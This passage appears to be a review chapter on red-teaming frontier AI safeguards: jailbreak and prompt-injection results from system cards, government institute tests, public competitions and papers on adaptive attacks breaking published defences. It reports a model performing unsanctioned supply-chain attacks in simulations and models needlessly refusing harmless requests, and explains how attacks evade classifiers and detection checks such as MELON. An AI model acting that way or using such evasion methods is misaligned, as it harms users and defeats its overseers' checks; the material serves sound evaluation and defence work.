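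### Prompt injections and Gray Swan's test

Astra resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI regards that test as saturated. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol.

Gray Swan's outside test used 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The two tests count differently, but that doesn't explain the gap between their results. If each attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to roughly 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a three- to fourfold drop.

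Astra improved far more against OpenAI's attacker than against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach, which probably explains some of the difference. The selection of attacks may explain more, because a curated collection is likely to contain many that have worked before. A company deciding whether to let Astra handle its email would be safer planning around the threefold improvement.

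Gray Swan's test was independent, but it used fixed attacks from contests that OpenAI dates to the first and second quarters of 2026. The latest was in April, months before Astra's release. Trying an attack 15 times gives it more chances to work, but nobody rewrites it between tries. An attacker who studied Astra itself might achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

### Attacks on Astra with its safeguards on

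A company needs to know whether an attack works against the complete product. OpenAI tested this by rerunning old jailbreaks, systematically varying them and running automated searches for new ones.

OpenAI had an unusually good way to judge cyber jailbreaks in ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark automatically checks how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. Astra scored 100% with its cyber restrictions relaxed. If a jailbroken Astra scores much lower, the jailbreak has got past the refusals but damaged the model's ability. A grader who only reads the answers could easily miss that damage.

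ExploitBench tests exploit writing, which is only one step in the attacks that most worry OpenAI. These include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems and a major break-in at international financial institutions. A jailbreak that helped with planning or with moving through a network might not raise a model's ExploitBench score.

The old jailbreaks and the variations on them produced no working exploits. The searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI does not state how many it found or how long each took to find. This omission is important because OpenAI's standard for Astra depends on how hard a universal jailbreak is to find.

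The only measure of testing effort OpenAI reports for Astra is computing. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, counting Astra's responses but not the attackers' work. This figure can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI measured only part of the work on Astra and the automated attackers had become more efficient. Someone without the testers' inside information would probably need more computing to find the same jailbreaks.

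OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. The idea makes sense, but the test results don't show how often a single attack defeats both. That number would be useful to publish because the case for several layers of protection depends on the layers failing on different attacks.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, using both people and automated methods. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, and then how much of its ability the model kept. For cyber attacks, a small part of ExploitBench served as a first screen before the full benchmark. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

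OpenAI's own searches had found some jailbreaks, so the outside teams' results don't show that there was nothing to find. The outside teams may have had less time or information, or OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses before those teams began testing. OpenAI's criteria may also have excluded jailbreaks that an attacker would still find useful. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which should at least make such criteria easier to compare.

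### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for responding safely to severe requests (0.998 versus 0.943), but it needlessly refused twice the share of harmless requests (2.2% versus 1.1%). The safety result matches OpenAI's report that Astra handles harmful requests more safely overall, but the refusal rate contradicts, for biology, its claim that Astra is more helpful with legitimate requests.

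SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a larger increase in wrongful refusals when it tested a safeguarded version of the system. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. A biologist who asks 50 harmless questions a week could get about two refusals a week instead of one every two weeks, if their questions resemble SecureBio's.

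Not all of the remaining 17.1% of harmful requests were dangerous failures. When testing Sol, SecureBio had noted that non-refusals can vary a lot in risk. It also counted an answer as a refusal when a group of models rated it as having no real substance. The test mostly shows which requests the safeguards are set to block, rather than how well they withstand attacks.

Safeguards can also block legitimate security research. Researchers often prove that a software flaw is serious by writing a small program that exploits it. Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with standard safeguards, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The programme restores this ability for honest researchers, but it also makes their accounts worth stealing. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to switch on extra account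 security. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed just 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, some of which the programme does not permit.

### A step backwards in GPT-6.2

OpenAI wrote in July that each new GPT release had become more robust over time. Its next major update after Astra, GPT-6.2, was an exception, at least for jailbreaks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day of the release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI found both new models less resistant to jailbreaks than before and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. He describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

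SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions built on the same model, with different safeguards switched on. One task asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous biological material. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra.

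An ordinary user would not have seen the problem, because every version with full production safeguards consistently refused the task. SecureBio found the weakness only because it could switch off one layer of safeguards and test the layer underneath. If the weakness had remained, an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance on this task. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

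SecureBio got access on October 26 and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received the updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before release. The work took three working weeks, with only one left for the repaired version. The European drafters quoted earlier thought at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to repeat a known test, but it leaves testers little time to find a new way around the repair.

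### Computing hours and people's hours

In Anthropic's published research on its classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues reported how many queries their testers sent, roughly how many hours they worked and how many serious jailbreaks they found. OpenAI's cards give the hours of computing used for its automated searches, but not the number of jailbreaks those searches found or the hours the four outside organisations spent.

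OpenAI's documents are more informative on other points. They compare a family of models on the same attacks, distinguish attackers used in training from held-out ones, and include outside results that are less favorable than the company's own. Anthropic's study covered one protective system and a small set of questions about weapons, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank the companies' models. If OpenAI also published the number of jailbreaks found and the working time each took, readers could begin to judge whether Astra meets the standard of effort the company set for it.

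## What government institutes have found

The UK's AISI publishes some of the figures on testers' effort that OpenAI's documents leave out. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. CAISI, its US counterpart, has focused more of its public work on prompt injection.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and use a computer on its user's behalf. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and CAISI attacked the released version afterwards. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a prompt injection. The resulting exploit worked about half the time and, by OpenAI's account, could take over the computer the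 agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

That is a high success rate for an attack this serious. If 200 users' agents encountered it, an attacker could expect to take over about 100 sessions. But the rate applies to a finished exploit, so it doesn't show how many criminals could have built one, and CAISI's testers already knew the system's architecture. Part of the weakness was in the software around the model, so a developer that tested only whether the model obeyed planted instructions could have missed it.

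AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse, with the deep access described earlier, and reported more than a dozen weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. This total is hard to interpret because a weakness might expose anything from a single answer to a whole subject. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards between rounds, so the later weaknesses were probably harder to find.

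### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from the comparison of two models' biological safeguards described earlier, in which the time needed to find an attack rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Once found, the two attacks were similarly effective. AISI reports that the first model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the second with 89%.

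The UK government's announcement of these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, referred to "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledged that every system could still be bypassed in some way. The improvement from the first model to the second seems large, but it comes from one attack on each of two unnamed models, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times harder to break. If an expert had happened to find the second attack in half the time, the increase would have been about 20-fold.

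The times are also for specialists. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That is encouraging for a developer mainly worried about amateurs, but less so if a specialist publishes the attack, because amateurs can then copy it, as they could with the one that broke the first model.

AISI made three more comparisons, which show how much protection varied at about the same time. In each, it measured how long experts took to develop a strong universal jailbreak, one that gets answers roughly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

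| What AISI compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Non-biological and biological requests to one model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

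AISI attributes the differences between companies mostly to how much work each has done on building and testing defences, and to which of its products get the strongest ones. Defences also differ between subjects because a company may add a monitoring model that looks only for biological misuse, which does not stop fraud, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. Even within one subject, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A company can easily hide such gaps by publishing a single robustness score.

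### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

AISI found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how often they gave in to attacks collected from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The comparison used attacks that AISI selected from the competition, without adapting them to each model. Attacks designed for each target might have given a different ranking. The result still makes it hard to argue that a developer can leave safeguards alone and wait for better models to fix the problem. AISI points out that greater capability can even help an attacker, for example when a model can read an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't.

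For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, better monitoring doesn't help because users can remove the monitor. They can also cheaply strip out the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on models that work with proteins and published the results on October 26, 2026. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, filtering the data was effective and selective, but the effect might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data.

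Strong safeguards on closed models may therefore delay misuse rather than prevent it permanently. AISI argues that governments and companies can use the delay to strengthen their defences before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. AISI's measurements suggest that the delay is short. In July 2026 it found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

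### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

On February 17, 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack relied only on whether the classifier blocked each input, which is about as much information as an ordinary user gets. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, and found only one fully successful attack.

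The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives results for biological misuse questions that the program had not used to develop the attack. Each question had a scoring guide for checking whether the answer contained specific technical details.

| Target | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question | Queries | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
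| The same, with basic prompting techniques added | 68% | 80.4% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Without the attack, the harmful questions had scored 0% against Anthropic's system. Anthropic confirmed that the new jailbreak would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI also confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack like it. OpenAI's confirmation covered attacks that don't start from a human-written example.

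The few hundred dollars spent on queries understates the full cost of the attack. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, so salaries would cost far more than the queries. AISI also used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the main model's refusals, though it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets, and the result doesn't show that they fail at this.

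The number of queries was probably a bigger obstacle than their price. AISI's OpenAI accounts were exempt from bans, and AISI acknowledges that OpenAI would probably have banned a standard account after repeated flags. At one query per second, 660,000 queries would take more than seven days. A classifier that scores each exchange separately can't detect such a campaign, even though the traffic as a whole would look very strange.

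AISI therefore advises companies to monitor patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one. It doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because its program is a general method of searching for weaknesses and could be run again on the improved classifiers. This monitoring seems sensible, but attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the company has to connect those accounts. It also has to catch the search early, because once an attacker has a working universal jailbreak, other people can use it without sending hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries.

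AISI gave both companies the results before publishing them, and it withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method.

### The cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got prohibited help with every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step requests in which the model worked as an agent. AISI had needed about as long to break the best biological safeguards it described in 2025. The targets and requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at least one company's cyber safeguards could no longer be broken in minutes.

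OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards after AISI broke an earlier version. AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found. This is evidence that OpenAI had fixed known problems, but it doesn't show how long it would take to find a new attack.

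AISI was better able to retest GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

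These jailbreaks were especially worrying because some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on the idea that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will struggle. For example, if each attempt has an independent 95% chance of working and a task needs 100 successes in a row, the attacker will finish the task only about 0.6% of the time. A jailbreak that keeps working for the whole task removes this obstacle. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

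OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.6 looks much better at first. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it succeeded on 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on 0%.

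The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. AISI looked for attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen and kept finding them. The two results are compatible, but AISI's is more relevant to a company estimating what a skilled attacker might do next. AISI's inside information would have made its searches faster, so an outsider might need much longer than a few hours.

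Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3. They too could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything these organisations found before launch. For AISI's findings, it says only that it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, which suggests that fixing individual jailbreaks had not made others rare.

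### Later models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and hand it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who wants Fable 5's full cyber abilities has to stop that handover. AISI tested the safeguards, as did bug-bounty participants, Anthropic staff and other outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI researchers later agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

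These judgements are favourable, but they are summaries by the company whose product was tested. Comparing them with AISI's results for GPT-5.6 requires knowing what each team attempted, for how long and with what access. A company could reasonably call a system "extremely difficult" to break if doing so took an expert team many days, even if the team found a universal jailbreak in every round.

OpenAI's chapter on safeguards for GPT-6 Astra describes jailbreak tests by private organisations, but none by a government institute. An AISI result like those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would have been especially useful, because Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software or services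 that the real target relies on. The study examined what Astra did without permission, not whether users could break its safeguards.

AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' statement that this was the first time any major model had been kept from AISI before launch.

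### A competition with 250,000 attacks

AISI and CAISI studied prompt injection with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, using data from a public competition that Gray Swan ran. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to turn 13 frontier models against their users while the models used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found at least one successful attack on every model.

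If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. Even a model that resisted 99.99% of attempts would then have had about an 85% chance of failing at least once, assuming that each attempt was independent. So although all 13 models failed, they may not have been equally weak.

The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. This agrees with AISI's comparison of capability and robustness, which used data from an earlier competition. A business choosing a model to handle its email should look specifically at prompt injection results, because the model with the best general scores may not be the most secure.

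After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models and in other situations. Some families of attack worked widely, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but attacks transferred less well in the other direction.

If testers can develop new attacks on only one model, the most robust one is probably the best choice, because attacks that work on it are likely to reveal problems in other models too. Attackers can likewise develop an attack on a leading company's product and then use it against less protected ones. A small developer therefore can't assume that nobody will bother to attack its model, since a working attack may already exist.

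Competitions bring in more people and ideas than one institute could on its own, but the organisers can't control how hard participants try on each target. A model may look more resistant to attack because its scenarios were less interesting or because people ran out of time. CAISI sees competitions as one way to keep tests up to date as attackers change their methods. It had stressed this need in an earlier post about its agent hijacking work, which included an experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI will also receive the participants' attacks and use them to improve its own measurements.

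### Tests across borders

Governments can test models with published weights without special access from the developer. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In some cases, the DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away users' login details. CAISI has an interest in promoting American AI, so it would be useful for other institutes to repeat the comparison. The competition gives some independent evidence that models differ widely in how vulnerable they are, though CAISI's account of it doesn't rank them by country.

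The UK and US institutes have also tested models together. They evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. This result is not evidence that its safeguards work, because a less capable model can still help criminals.

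A wider group of institutes held a joint exercise on AI agents, which AISI announced in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and aimed to improve how the institutes test agents. Such work on methods addresses a problem with the results above, which use measures that can't be converted into one another. AISI measures hours of expert effort, CAISI reported how often its ChatGPT Agent exploit worked, and the competition counted successful attacks.

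The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared best practice. Its members don't all get the same models to test. In September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, by then the older version.

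## What a fixed list of attacks misses

Testers can see what a fixed list misses by attacking one model twice, first with known prompts and then with attacks made for that model. CAISI did this in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet experiment mentioned above, which it described on its *Technical Blog* in January 2025.

The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an AI agent comes across planted instructions while doing routine tasks with simulated tools. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did. AgentDojo's strongest standard attack hijacked the agent only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

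The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, so the testers had found a weakness in the model that wasn't limited to a few tasks. Anyone who saw only the 11% would have thought Anthropic had mostly solved the problem. But skilled people developed these attacks, so the 81% doesn't show how often attacks by a program or an ordinary criminal would have succeeded.

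CAISI also showed that trying each attack once can understate the risk. It made 25 attempts at each of five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Average success rose from 57% to 80% with the same attacks, because the model's behaviour varied randomly between attempts. A tester who lacks the resources for adaptive attacks can therefore at least repeat the fixed ones.

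### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Some defences only change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. Other defences train the model itself on known attacks. Attacks on one such model, Meta-SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in the standard AgentDojo test and 96% of the time under the adaptive search.

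A defence called MELON shows why it helps an attacker to know the design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. A search that used no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time on one model. When the attacker was given a description of the design, it soon wrote instructions that applied only during the real run, and success rose to 95%. A list of attacks that predates MELON would include such instructions only by luck.

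Nasr and colleagues also ran both AgentDojo's standard template and their own search on the same combinations of model and defence. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
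| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A company that added any of these defences and reran the template would have seen a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. The search results suggest that Spotlighting helped somewhat and that PromptGuard made no difference. On Gemini, the template had a 0% success rate against both MELON and PIGuard, but the search broke MELON considerably more often than PIGuard.

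Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts rather than from adapting, since the template is a single attack and the search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario. Some of the defences also block a lot of legitimate work. GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 54% with it.

### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers the newer Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks were meant to make the models answer 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The static attacks disguised each request in six well-known ways, such as encoding it or framing it as role-play. The adaptive attacks included TAP, the tree search described earlier.

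Against Fable 5, the static templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%) and tree search in 393 of 7,826 (5.02%). Against Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.17% and 8.52%. The percentages have different denominators because each request counts as six attempts for the templates, one per disguise, but as one for tree search, however many prompts the search sent. Even if the 17 successes against Fable 5 were all on different requests, the templates broke only 0.22% of requests. Tree search broke at least 23 times as many, a large difference but much smaller than the one between the percentages.

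The search also had more chances to succeed than the templates did, because Franco set it to try three revisions of up to four prompts over three rounds, or up to 36 prompts per request. If it always used all 36, it got a harmful answer from Fable 5 about once in 720 prompts, compared with once in 2,760 for the templates. For Opus 4.8, the rates would be closer, at one in 420 and one in 590. The search prunes weak branches and can stop early, so its actual rate per prompt was probably higher. A developer should still care most about the rate per request, because an attacker can easily send extra prompts. But the comparison can't show how much of the search's advantage came from adapting its prompts rather than sending more of them.

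A fast model scored the answers during each attack, and a panel of five models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strictest judge, confirming 20% of the answers it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%, so most of the final successes needed all four of the others to agree. Because the panel reviewed only apparent successes, it could remove false alarms but couldn't catch harmful answers that the fast scorer had missed, and nobody checked the results by hand on a large scale. The success rates also depend heavily on the voting rule. Fable 5's rate across tree search and a one-shot persuasion attack was 2.72%, but requiring a unanimous vote would have cut it to 0.82%.

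Franco added Fable 5.1 to the study months later and tested it against only those two attacks. Its combined rate was 8.19%, higher than Fable 5's, but the difference could reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker target. Franco had by then replaced the open-weight model that wrote the attacks with a newer one from the same family, and had also changed the model that guided the tree search.

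Franco doubts that the new attacker explains the whole difference. Success rose far more with persuasion (from 0.42% to 7.63%) than with tree search (from 5.02% to 8.75%), and a better attacker should have helped both about equally. This argument is not very convincing, because the quality of the writing probably matters most when the attacker gets only one try. Franco also points out that tree search's success on child-safety requests fell to nearly half its earlier level, which is harder to explain by a stronger attacker. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco had not done this.

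Part of Fable 5's good result came from not replying. It returned nothing on 44% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% and 10.1%). Not replying still keeps harmful information from an attacker, but a company would want to know whether legitimate users also get no reply.

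### More attempts or better ones

Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts than a fixed list does, so a higher success rate doesn't prove that they learned anything. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested the effects of extra attempts and learning separately.

They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios, such as drafting replies to support tickets or assessing a supplier's security. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the target's earlier replies, while the target had no memory of earlier rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and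 colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than one with a single attempt, even if it learned nothing along the way. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts but letting only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none. In two of the 13 wins, the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably harmless, but excluding them still leaves a clear difference of 11 to 0.

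Hu and colleagues' small attacker did better without seeing its failures, but Jain and colleagues used some of the leading models of early 2026, which may learn more from a refusal. The same attacks also succeeded less often when the target could remember earlier rounds (31.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% when it could not).

An attack can work without reacting to the model's replies. In Franco's study, the persuasion attack rewrote each request once, without feedback, and did almost as well against Fable 5.1 as tree search did. More than half of tree search's recorded successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, when the attacker has normally not yet seen a refusal. Much of the advantage over the old templates may therefore have come from writing a new prompt for each request.

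Adapting an attack to a group of models can help much less than adapting it to each model. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker that used earlier results to choose one template for a whole group of models succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for a fixed template. When the attacker knew which model it faced and could choose a template for each, success rose by about 10 percentage points. The size of this gain depended on how the researchers weighted the results, and success fell on GPT-4o.

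Testing with a weak adaptive attack can overstate a defence's strength even more than testing with a fixed list. *SecOPD* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Static attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack only 5.5%, but an attacker optimised against the defence succeeded 94.0% of the time.

The same experiment shows that a defence can do well under a strong adaptive attack. The optimised attacker succeeded 97.9% of the time against an undefended model but only 9.0% of the time against the new defence *SecOPD* introduces. The defence's designers ran this test themselves, so an independent attack would be useful.

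### Why lists go out of date

Published attack prompts can end up in a model's training data. The model may then learn to refuse those prompts without learning to resist variations of them. *SoK* (2026) tested this by training two older open models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on a new set, so the training gave some protection beyond HarmBench. The retrained models still failed 32.1% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models. Exposure to the test can therefore explain only part of the newer models' progress.

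The results for some classifiers look worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available models that screen prompts for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of public test prompts but only 33.8% of the prompts Young wrote for the study. The accuracy of one of IBM's classifiers fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into training data. But many of the new prompts were disguised as ordinary business or research requests, so they may have been harder to recognise as harmful.

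Keeping a list secret prevents developers from training on its exact prompts, but it may not keep the test useful for long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks in general, found no meaningful difference between public and private tests in how far models had outgrown them, and found that a benchmark's age mattered most. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests one possible reason: a model can adapt to the format of security tests without having seen the questions.

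Lists also reflect the weaknesses of the models that people attacked to make them. A prompt gets onto a list because it worked on some model, and developers then have time to block it. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried several older jailbreak methods on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they either didn't work or triggered filters before reaching the model. A newer method partly worked. A test with only the older methods would have given Sol an almost perfect score.

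Two models trained the same way can have different weak points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with the same training data and safety training. Some pairs differed only in the random seed for pretraining, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The best of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of these pairs. The figure was 67% for pairs that shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed for later training.

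The differences were smaller on average. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run. So an old list might still show roughly how often a similar model fails, but is a poor way to find the new model's worst weakness, which is what an attacker wants. These models had only about a billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

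Jain and colleagues found a larger effect with much bigger models. They replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests unchanged. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the model they had first beaten, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. As in Gray Swan's competition, success also depended on the direction of transfer. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A list built against a weak model may therefore reveal very little about a stronger one.

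### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are better than adaptive ones for comparing two versions of a model. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts each time, so a higher success rate could come from a model that resists attacks less well, a better attacker or luck. Fixed tests also require few enough resources to run on every new version, which is valuable because resistance can fall between releases, as it did with GPT-6.2.

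Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, show how to make such comparisons more informative. MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests. It sent each request plainly and then again in the form of known jailbreaks. The benchmark's main measure is

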